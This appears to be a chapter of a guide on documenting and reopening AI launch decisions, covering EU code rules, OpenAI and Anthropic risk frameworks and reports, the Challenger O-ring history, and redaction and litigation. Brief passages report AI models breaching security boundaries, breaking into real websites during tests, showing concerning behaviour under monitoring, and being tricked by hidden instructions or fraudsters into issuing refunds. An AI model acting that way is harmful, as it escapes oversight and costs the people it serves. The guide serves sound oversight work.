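A reopening trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that requires the organisation to decide a settled question again. Each trigger needs a source for the measurement, a person who monitors it, and a rule for what happens until somebody decides.

OpenAI described a strict rule for pausing work in August 2026, when it expanded the monitoring of its models during research. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

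OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a much weaker trigger for its own revision. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI expected, but did not commit, to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before OpenAI had made the update, as the company announced in September 2026. The framework does require OpenAI to halt the model's development until the company has specified safeguards to a Critical standard.

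A refusal should also have triggers for reopening it. The retailer could record that it will reconsider automatic refunds when a model makes six errors or fewer in 2,500. The product manager then knows what test result to bring, and the reviewers don't have to hear the proposal every month.

### Who may ask, and how an objection gets a hearing

If a trigger occurs, nobody should need permission to reopen the question. The person who watches the measurement tells the decider, who has to hold the review even if the result looks like a fluke. If the decider concludes that it was a fluke, they have to record that conclusion.

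No list of triggers will cover everything, so people also need a way to object when none applies. At the retailer, any staff member can send the operations manager a short note naming the decision, the new fact or the mistake, and what might happen if the company does nothing. The manager has five working days to reopen the question, order a test, or decline and cite the part of the record that already answers the point. If the harm could be serious and hard to undo, the manager suspends the permission before investigating.

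Someone other than the original decider should hear appeals, as with a dissent before launch. Refused objections should stay attached to the record, because nobody will notice a pattern if each refusal sits in a separate inbox. If three different people complain within two months that the approvers are too hurried, that is evidence of a problem, even though a single complaint may not be.

Employees need to know about a decision before they can object to it, and OpenAI lets them request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee can also raise concerns about possible breaches of the framework or about how the company implements it. Concerns about implementation may include a launch that followed the rules and still looks mistaken, but the company's promise to investigate covers only noncompliance.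 The EU's Code of Practice lists the freedom to challenge decisions about risk as one sign of a healthy culture, but it doesn't give anyone a right to a rehearing.

People outside the company sometimes know more about a model than its staff do. Under the same code, developers give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an older one. A developer may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, which roughly limits how long it can keep an awkward result from people who might ask for a new decision.

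### Existing rules for advanced models

Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models, is the most detailed public rule on reopening. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The code gives five examples of such grounds, all of which have equivalents in a small company.

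| Ground in Measure 7.6 | What it might be at the retailer |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in advance under Measure 7.2 has come true | The supplier replaces version 4.1 |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or access change materially, for example through more training or new tools | The assistant gains access to customers' order histories |
| The model's use, or the systems that contain it, change materially | The shop offers the assistant to trade customers, who place much larger orders |
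| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Another shop that rents the same model pays out on forged complaints |
| Tests prove less informative than the developer thought, or much better ones appear | Gill Foster learns that people can hide instructions in a photograph, which her 200 test complaints did not cover |

The last two grounds can arise without any change to the developer's own model, so a company that reopens decisions only when it releases something new would miss them.

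A developer that deliberately changes its model has to finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. If the grounds for an update arise in any other way, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of them. Each update includes a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if no one has noticed a problem. This doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified. These exceptions remove only the six-monthly duty, so the developer still has to update the report if customers find a dangerous new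 use for an unchanged model.

OpenAI applies this rule with slightly different wording. Every six months, it decides whether to update the report, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code's exception has no such qualifier, and it also takes into account changes in the model's tendencies and access. OpenAI's version is more practical because developers adjust their models constantly, but it gives the company another judgement that it could make in its own favour. Both texts measure change from the last update, so a series of small changes can still add up to a material one.

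Deep reviews take a lot of work, so the code pairs them with lighter tests. Developers run these at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of training or a jump in the number of users, and a worrying result leads to a fuller assessment. The retailer could do the same by rerunning 50 old test complaints every Monday and calling a review only if the answers change.

#### Relying on an earlier model

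The "similarly safe or safer" test in Appendix 2 of the code formally lets an old decision settle a new case. It starts with a safe reference model, which must either have passed the full assessment and had its report received by the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety.

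A new model then has to pass three checks for a given risk. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could come about. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, both in general and on abilities relevant to that risk, though the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. The developer has to leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

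A model that passes for one risk can avoid outside evaluation for that risk, and a model that passes for every risk can also avoid the six-monthly updates.

Small gains can add up to a large one if a company compares each new model only with the last one it approved. If it lets through gains of 2% as too small to matter, the score will be 22% higher after ten models, though nobody will have approved a gain of more than 2%. Comparing all ten with the same reference would stop this at the second or third model. The code seems to guard against such drift, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment can't serve as a reference for others. But models that were already on the market when the chapter appeared can serve as references without having had that assessment, which makes them the weakest precedents in the scheme.

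If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete every step it skipped for the dependent model. Six months is a long time if the reference model lost its status because it proved dangerous. But an incident with the reference model would also count as one with a "similar model" under Measure 7.6, so the developer might have to act sooner.

#### When OpenAI reuses a Safeguards Report

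OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires review of a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release externally and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it.

An unchanged model can also need a new review. OpenAI's examples are letting customers train it further, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then run and alter), or adding significant features. A safeguard that relies on requests passing through OpenAI's servers stops working once people run the model on their own computers. If it isn't clear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

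The rule is weaker for small updates. They need review if they bring an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, but someone has to test the update to find such an increase. Under the framework, models derived from one below the High threshold also ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This assumption is sensible as long as a quick test supports it.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to reopen many decisions at once. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes first. Among workloads that had to move to more secure environments, the company prioritized safety and alignment research. Pausing and reviewing every workload takes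 more work than fixing the one that failed, but a company that does so doesn't have to assume the others are sound.

### How a precedent hardened at NASA

The main objection to this approach is that precedent makes mistakes harder to correct. Once a decision is on file, people can rely on it just by citing it, but anyone who doubts it has to show why. Asking "what is new?" makes this worse by turning away people who have no new facts but think the first group judged badly. Each time a review lets the decision stand, the decision also looks better supported, even if nobody has checked the original reasoning.

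The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example. The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to hold. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

Damage to the rings first appeared in 1981. After a flight in February 1984 came back with damage in two joints, engineers calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, this narrow margin became the basis for accepting damage on later flights.

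In June 1985, staff took apart the nozzle joint of a booster that had flown in April. The first of the joint's two sealing rings had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The second had held but was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint held until staff had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

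Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed. Six of these flights came before Challenger's last, and the commission's table lists signs of heat, gas or erosion at the O-rings on five of them. Mulloy testified that the constraint meant checking, before each launch, whether the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base". That test differs from Marshall's definition, and it gets easier to pass over time because each flight that returns safely with a damaged ring adds that damage to the experience base.

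The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints between segments was also suspect. Mulloy answered that NASA had traced the nozzle failure to a leak test at too low a pressure, which could miss a bad seal, and had since raised the pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

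On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, raised the right objection in writing to the company's vice president of engineering. He called the old position, to keep flying while looking for a fix, "mistakenly accepted". He then cited the new fact, the failed nozzle ring, and explained why the same failure between booster segments could kill people. Thiokol set up a task force three weeks later. By October Boisjoly was complaining that management did not support it, and the flights continued.

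The officials in charge of the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the six waivers, and the readiness papers for the flight, several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that everyone knew, but the commission rejected this claim. NASA had reclassified the joint in 1982 as having no reliable backup, but several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still gave the old rating long afterwards.

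The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the three most controversial apparent rule violations in the Challenger case were all "completely in accordance with NASA rules", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan had started from the hypothesis that people were breaking the rules, and studied these three cases in depth. Commissioners had treated the waivers as reckless, but a waiver was a formal procedure. Vaughan's explanation became known as the normalisation of deviance, which the engineering magazine Create Digital defines as the tendency to accept a technical anomaly as normal because it has not yet led to catastrophe.

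The commission found that Marshall had breached one rule, NASA's requirement to report launch constraints to the programme manager above it. But on Vaughan's account, an auditor who checked only whether the waivers followed procedure would have passed them. An auditor could make the same mistake with AI launch records by checking only that they are complete, signed and easy to find.

### Three safeguards and their costs

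An expiry date puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight, so it effectively expired after a few weeks, but the expiry didn't help. A renewal has to meet the original standard with current evidence, and "no problems since last time" should not be enough. For the booster joints, this would have meant showing that the damage would not recur, as Marshall's definition required.

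It makes sense to give pilots, exceptions and decisions based on little evidence shorter expiry dates than other decisions, because renewals take time. If every approval from Microsoft's nearly 2,500 yearly reviews lapsed after six months, each product still running would need at least one more review, which could roughly double the work. Reviewers with that many renewals would soon start signing them without reading them.

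A second safeguard is to review exceptions together. One exception may be reasonable even if a sixth in a row is not, and a reviewer who sees only the latest can't tell which it is. An organisation could rule that the third exception to the same requirement goes to somebody senior to the person who granted the first two, who then reviews all three together. At NASA, this would have brought the O-rings to the programme manager before the flight of 3 October 1985, nearly four months before the accident. The EU code has a modest version of this safeguard, in which developers assess their own safety framework at least once a year and list every instance when they departed from it.

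Reviewing past exceptions together might not have saved Challenger. On 19 August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol managers briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix. Seeing the whole history at once makes a trend easier to notice, but the people presenting it still choose the conclusion. Counting exceptions also tempts teams to loosen the rule instead, so a change to the rule should count as an exception too.

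Someone other than the person who granted the exceptions therefore needs to review them, because a fresh reviewer has no earlier approval to defend. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold. A fresh reviewer is most useful when given the original standard and all the evidence so far, but not the approvals in between, and asked for a decision. Such a reviewer at NASA in autumn 1985 would have compared a predicted maximum O-ring erosion of 0.090 inches with a measured 0.171. In Fischhoff's experiments, people who were told to ignore an outcome they already knew could not do so. If earlier approvals have a similar effect, leaving them out should work better than telling the reviewer to ignore them.

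Fresh reviewers are slow, though. They may need two days to learn what the regular group already knows, and some of their questions will already have good answers. They also lack the familiarity with a system that lets an experienced engineer notice when something is slightly off. Few organisations can use a fresh reviewer for every renewal. A reasonable compromise is to use one whenever exceptions have accumulated, whenever a system gains a new capability, and once a year for anything that could cause serious harm.

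### One assistant, three reviews

An invented train company wants an assistant to answer passengers' questions about tickets and delays. It defines a serious error as an answer that would cost a passenger more than £20 or make them miss the last train home. Over seven months it holds three reviews, numbered TA-1 to TA-3.

| Entry | TA-1, 2 February | TA-2, 11 May | TA-3, 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|
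| Question | May the assistant answer passengers' questions? | Does TA-1 still hold? | May the assistant issue refunds itself? |
| What is new | Everything | Three months of real conversations | Access to the payment system |
| Evidence | 0 serious errors in 600 tests; upper bound 0.5% | 2 serious errors in 3,000 audited conversations; upper bound 0.21% | 0 wrong payments in 600 test claims; 0 serious errors when staff repeated the February tests with payments switched on |
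| Rule | No more than about 100 serious errors a month, even at the upper bound | As in TA-1 | No more than £10,000 lost in a month, even if every payment is wrong |
| Outcome | Pilot approved | TA-1 stands | Refunds approved within limits |
| Scope | 20,000 conversations a month; no payments; until 31 October | Unchanged | Up to £20 each and 500 a month; until 31 October |
| Reopens if | An audit of 3,000 finds nine or more serious errors; the model changes; the assistant gains a new power | Unchanged | Six or more wrong payments in a month; any payment won by a trick |
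| Effect on earlier records | None | Dated note added to TA-1 | TA-1 amended: "no payments" becomes "payments only under TA-3" |

In February, the company had no errors to count, but that doesn't mean the error rate was zero. If the true rate were 0.5%, the assistant would get through 600 independent tests without a serious error only about 5% of the time. So 0.5% is a 95% upper bound, a rate that the true one probably doesn't exceed. The calculation is

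(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.5%.

At 20,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean about 100 serious errors. This is a cautious upper estimate, and the real number might be five. The head of passenger services approved the pilot because the call centre could correct 100 errors a month, and capped the number of conversations because it could not correct many more.

By May, staff had read 3,000 conversations picked at random from about 60,000 and found two serious errors. The company had learned that the assistant's error rate was probably below the earlier upper bound, so the two errors didn't show that it had got worse since February, when it had made none. If the true rate were 0.21%, a sample of 3,000 would contain two errors or fewer about 5% of the time. The upper bound had therefore fallen to 0.21%, or about 42 serious errors a month, and the most likely figure was about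 13 a month.

No trigger had occurred, and the decision stood. The new bound would have allowed a cap of about 47,000 conversations under the same rule, but the cap stayed at 20,000 because nobody had asked for a higher one or checked whether the rest of the service could handle it.

The trigger of nine errors is also a compromise. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would set it off in about 96% of audits of that size. One with a rate of 0.2%, which the company would be happy to keep, would still set it off about 15% of the time and lead to an unnecessary review.

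All these figures rest on assumptions that belong in the record:

- *The sample is random.* Staff drew the conversations from all of them, including those that passengers abandoned. Reading only the ones that led to complaints would give a different rate.
- *The auditors recognise serious errors.* If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.42%, and the decision still stands. If they catch a third, it rises to 0.63%, and the decision fails.
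- *Errors are independent.* A strike could make hundreds of answers wrong on the same day. There was no strike between February and May, so the audit is no guide to what would happen in one.
- *The future resembles the sample.* The bound applies to the same model, answering the same kinds of question from the same kinds of passenger.

The February figure needs one more assumption, that questions written by staff resemble those passengers ask. This was the weakest assumption, and the May audit removed the need for it. The company didn't add the two sets of results together because only the February figure relied on this assumption.

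In September, the product team wanted the assistant to issue refunds itself. The audited conversations provided no evidence that it could, because none of them included a payment. But the company did not need to reconsider whether the assistant could answer questions, provided that it still answered them as well as before. Staff repeated the 600 February tests with the payment system connected, in case the assistant had started offering refunds instead of explanations. It made no serious errors, so the company reopened only the question about refunds.

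A member of the fraud team who had attended neither earlier review joined this one and objected that the product team's calculation treated errors as accidents. Zero wrong payments in 600 test claims again gave an upper bound of 0.5%, or two or three wrong payments in 500. But a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it every day and tell others, and the error rate on honest claims does not limit how often this happens. The company therefore based its rule on the most it could lose, 500 payments of £20, or £10,000 a month.

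The permission to issue refunds ends on 31 October, the same day as the permission to answer questions, because the assistant can't do one without the other. If the repeated tests had produced serious errors, the company would have had to reopen both.

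## Explaining to outsiders why a system was allowed to advance

In January, a newspaper reports that fraudsters are tricking shops' AI assistants into paying refunds, and the furniture retailer receives five enquiries about its own assistant. They come from one of its directors, an official at the data protection regulator, a solicitor whose client is suing the shop, a customer whose refund somebody else has claimed, and a journalist. The October record contains most of what they want to know, but it also contains Gill Foster's account of how to trick the assistant, so the retailer can't send everyone a copy.

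### What each reader needs

| Reader | Typical question | What the reader needs from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Did somebody take a risk that was ours to take? | The largest possible loss, who accepted it and on what authority, any dissent, any missed conditions |
| Regulator | Did the company follow the law and its own rules? | The full record, with evidence, dates and later amendments |
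| Court | What did the company know, and when? | The record as it stood on the day, with a history of who has changed it since |
| Affected person | Why did this happen to me, and who can put it right? | What the assistant may do, who checks it, and where to complain |
| Public | Should we trust this system? | The decision, the main reasons and doubts, and a note of what the company is holding back |

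The customer probably has little interest in error rates. A page explaining three things is more useful to them than the whole October record: the assistant prepares refunds, a member of staff approves them, and the shop will still pay a genuine claim.

Legislators ask more than a company might expect about what a review covered and whether anyone raised concerns. In August 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information about security incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real websites during tests. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including two that test results alone would not settle. The first was which period, models and types of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it found were the only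 ones. The second was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand.

### One record in several versions

The safest method is to write the full record first and cut it to make the other versions. If the press office writes a separate account, the reasons tend to change. Anthropic works from a single text for its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of safety goals. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the whole document, and the public receives it with parts removed.

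Each cut needs a note that lets the reader follow the reasoning across the gap. The retailer's full record includes the refund figures and the untested risk from pasted instructions. A public version prepared in October might read:

> The current model made more than twice as many errors as our limit allows, so a member of staff approves every refund. [Figures removed because they show how many customers return goods. The board has seen them.] [One untested weakness removed because describing it would help fraudsters. It could lead to wrong refunds. Staff approval is our main safeguard until we finish testing in November.]

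A black bar would also hide what kind of facts were withheld and how much the decision depended on them. The retailer can check a public version by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the full one and asking them to explain the reasons for the decision. If they can't, the notes need more detail.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic marks one redaction fairly well and another poorly. The company argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor for experience with the older model to be informative, and says in a footnote to that claim that it removed some content to protect intellectual property. Readers can see which claim the missing text supports, but not how heavily the claim depends on it. But one entry in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell even the topic.

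Notes like these still come from the organisation that chose the cuts, so it helps if an outsider has read the full text. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its pilot report on sabotage either because the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or because it was commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from it. The company showed the full text to METR and to its own stress-testing team and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

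METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, takes a simpler approach. METR states near the top that none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to guess whether the redacted information affected its conclusions.

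### Judging a decision on the reasons given at the time

The public version of a launch decision record may leave out some reasons, but it should not add new ones. American law similarly holds government agencies to the reasons they originally gave for a decision.

While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought preferred shares in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, because it believed that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required it to refuse. In *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the rulings did not require this. The SEC also defended its order by citing its long experience of reorganisations, but the court sent the case back because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The SEC then reached the same result, this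 time citing its experience, and the court upheld it in 1947. An agency may therefore reach the same decision on better grounds, provided that it decides again.

The court applied the rule to a much larger decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there. In September 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, ended it, saying it was unlawful. After a judge asked for a fuller explanation, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo in June 2018 that kept Duke's decision and added policy reasons.

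The court held, five to four, that Nielsen could have explained Duke's reasons more fully or made a new decision with reasons of her own. She had kept the old decision instead, so the court disregarded her new reasons. It found Duke's reasoning inadequate, partly because Duke had not considered how people relied on the programme. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the rule lets the public respond to an agency's reasons in time, and gives people confidence that those reasons are not just a convenient position for a lawsuit.

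In a partial dissent, Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule is meant for arguments that lawyers invent in court. He saw little point in making the department reissue reasons that Nielsen, who ran it, had already published. The objection has some force in a company, where the same person may sign both decisions, but a new dated entry takes only ten minutes.

The rule binds government agencies, which exercise powers the legislature gave them, but not companies. A court hearing a customer's claim against the retailer could consider evidence Pritchard never saw. The rule is only an analogy for launches, but it is useful to readers who want to judge the decision as well as the system.

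METR's criticism of the "very low" rating for automated research in the February Risk Report shows how those two judgements can differ. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording of the questions could skew the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public reports of the model automating a key field.

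Under the *Chenery* rule, that report would be sent back to Anthropic, which would have to give better reasons. Someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous can reasonably use the later evidence. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. It directs readers to the first, so they can still see the company's argument before outsiders improved it.

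### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the fullest public attempts to explain why a developer keeps launching models. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. The company must explain how it chose the threats it assesses, give the test evidence for each model, and discuss how well the safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role, the report also needs the extra approvals described earlier.

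Anthropic commits to keeping its later practices in line with the safeguards its reports describe, or to reporting noteworthy departures. It must also give each unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full text. Anthropic cut the number because it had grown and some material was too sensitive to share so widely. The other staff with regular clearance now receive a minimally redacted version.

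#### What the two reports say about earlier decisions

The February report has a section near the end for reviewing past decisions to continue or discontinue developing and deploying increasingly capable models. It contained no reviews because this was the first official Risk Report. Instead, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", since the risks were low and staying at the frontier let the company do useful work. That is a reason to launch models in general. It would support nearly any launch the company rated low-risk, so readers learn little from it about why Anthropic made Opus 4.6 available when it did and to the people it did.

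The July policy describes a narrower duty than the February report did, limited to certain internal deployments between reports.

The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" because it found that its original analysis "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". These were the contractors' platforms without biological weapons filters. Because the company stated both ratings and the reason for the change, readers can distinguish what it believed in February from what it learned later.

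The August report also covers a launch that the public could not see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. That doesn't explain why the company would keep such a useful model to itself. thezvi suggests two plausible reasons, that the model is highly specialised or that it is too dangerous to release, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from each.

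Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before letting staff use it widely, and first ran it in places with better controls. According to thezvi's account of the report, this review was much shorter than one for a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied mainly on tests of earlier snapshots of the model. thezvi was glad the review existed but questioned the order of the reviews, arguing that the main one should come before wide internal use if that is the most dangerous step.

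#### The weeks between reports

The most contested decision came between the two reports. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Before letting more staff use it as an agent, the company ran a new 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April, when it announced the model. One critic quotes a passage from the update in which Anthropic conceded that it had not known how much risk the model posed when internal use began.

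That critic's post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the update was probably late. The policy then in force required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Some outside companies had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April. Whether Anthropic broke the rule depends on what counts as a public deployment, which the policy didn't define.

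A separate rule gave the company 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant extra risks. The update appeared 42 days after internal use began, but the policy set no deadline for that determination, so the post's author could not tell whether Anthropic had missed this deadline. Version 3.4 still counts the 30 days from the determination. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Somebody would still have to judge what "substantially" means, but the deadline would run from the deployment date, which an auditor could check.

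Anthropic documented its corrections to the update well. Three days after publication, it added a changelog that names each altered section and describes the change. One section, for example, now refers to Anthropic's evaluations in general instead of to a single one.

#### Who checks the reports from outside

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The redaction condition is fairly robust, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets it. The capability condition depends on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which METR already thought plausible in August. Anthropic's own judgment about the threshold therefore determines whether it has to let outsiders check that judgment.

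If a review takes place, the reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there, and the trust has to approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on the redactions. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, so the review can't hold up the decision, though it could embarrass the company. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

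Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should do so next time at the latest. Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out, misrepresented or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes the model returned a broadly favourable review with three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had removed an entire incident, among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published an abstract version.

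The model's review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed internally about whether to raise the risk rating, which a final rating alone would not have shown the public. A model trained by the company under review is not an independent auditor, and 24 minutes is a short time for a review, but the model had read material that outsiders could not.

### What the law requires developers to hand over

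The disclosure rules in the EU's Code of Practice mainly serve a regulator. Under Measure 7.7, a developer gives the AI Office its report on a model by the time it places the model on the market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. The report includes the justification for proceeding that Measure 7.2 calls for. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version containing that justification. Updated reports are due within five business days.

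Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep documentation about the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The developer must also record the key decisions in its risk assessment, so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. The public may get much less, because Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and lets them remove sensitive material.

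California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is aimed more at informing the public. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks and the role of any outside evaluators.

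SB 53 therefore requires a large developer to explain how it makes such decisions in general, but not to publish who approved a particular model or why. Anthropic's Risk Reports give more of the reasons than the law requires, and the company addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

SB 53 has a useful rule on redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the kind of material and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the material, and keep the original for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be fined just for publishing a reassuring version that contradicts its internal record.

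As of early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They brought the act much closer to California's law and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

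None of these rules covers the retailer, which rents its model. Its supplier may have to follow all three, and the retailer can ask for the published reports before its own launch review.

### Lawsuits, privilege and missing records

Company lawyers reasonably object to candid records, because people who sue a company can demand relevant documents, and every objection it records gives them more to quote. Foster's prediction that staff will stop reading, for example, would sound damning in court after a fraud. The judge or jury would already know that the fraud had happened, and would be as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else.

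Legal privilege protects less than people often hope. It covers confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and documents prepared mainly for a lawsuit. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a railway worker's widow asked for the board's internal report on the collision that killed him. The board had commissioned it to prevent further accidents and to inform its solicitors. The House of Lords ordered the board to hand it over because litigation had not been the dominant purpose. American courts reason similarly. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One give customers a consultant's report on its data breach, although lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed much the same report anyway.

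A launch decision record is mainly for business use, so most of it would probably fail the same test. Copying in a lawyer or marking it "privileged" won't change that. The retailer can put legal advice in a separate memo and note in the record only that Pritchard received advice on 14 October. This also makes the record safer to share, since showing legal advice to outsiders can end its protection.

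A launch decision can become evidence in a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch the model in May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death, and in 2024 it told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners on safety for the launch.

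A record made in May 2024 could help either side. It might show that nobody with relevant knowledge had asked for a delay, or that the decision-maker had a good answer to those who did. It might also confirm the allegation. Without a record, the lawyers would still have emails, chat messages and former employees' memories. These contain objections at least as blunt as those in a record, but seldom include the decision-maker's reply.

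Missing records can also hurt a company in court. Under the American federal rules, a court may penalise a party that loses electronic documents it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. These penalties don't apply to records that were never written, but if a company normally records every launch review, its opponents may use a missing entry as evidence that no review took place. The retailer can set a fixed period for keeping records and suspend deletion as soon as it expects a claim.

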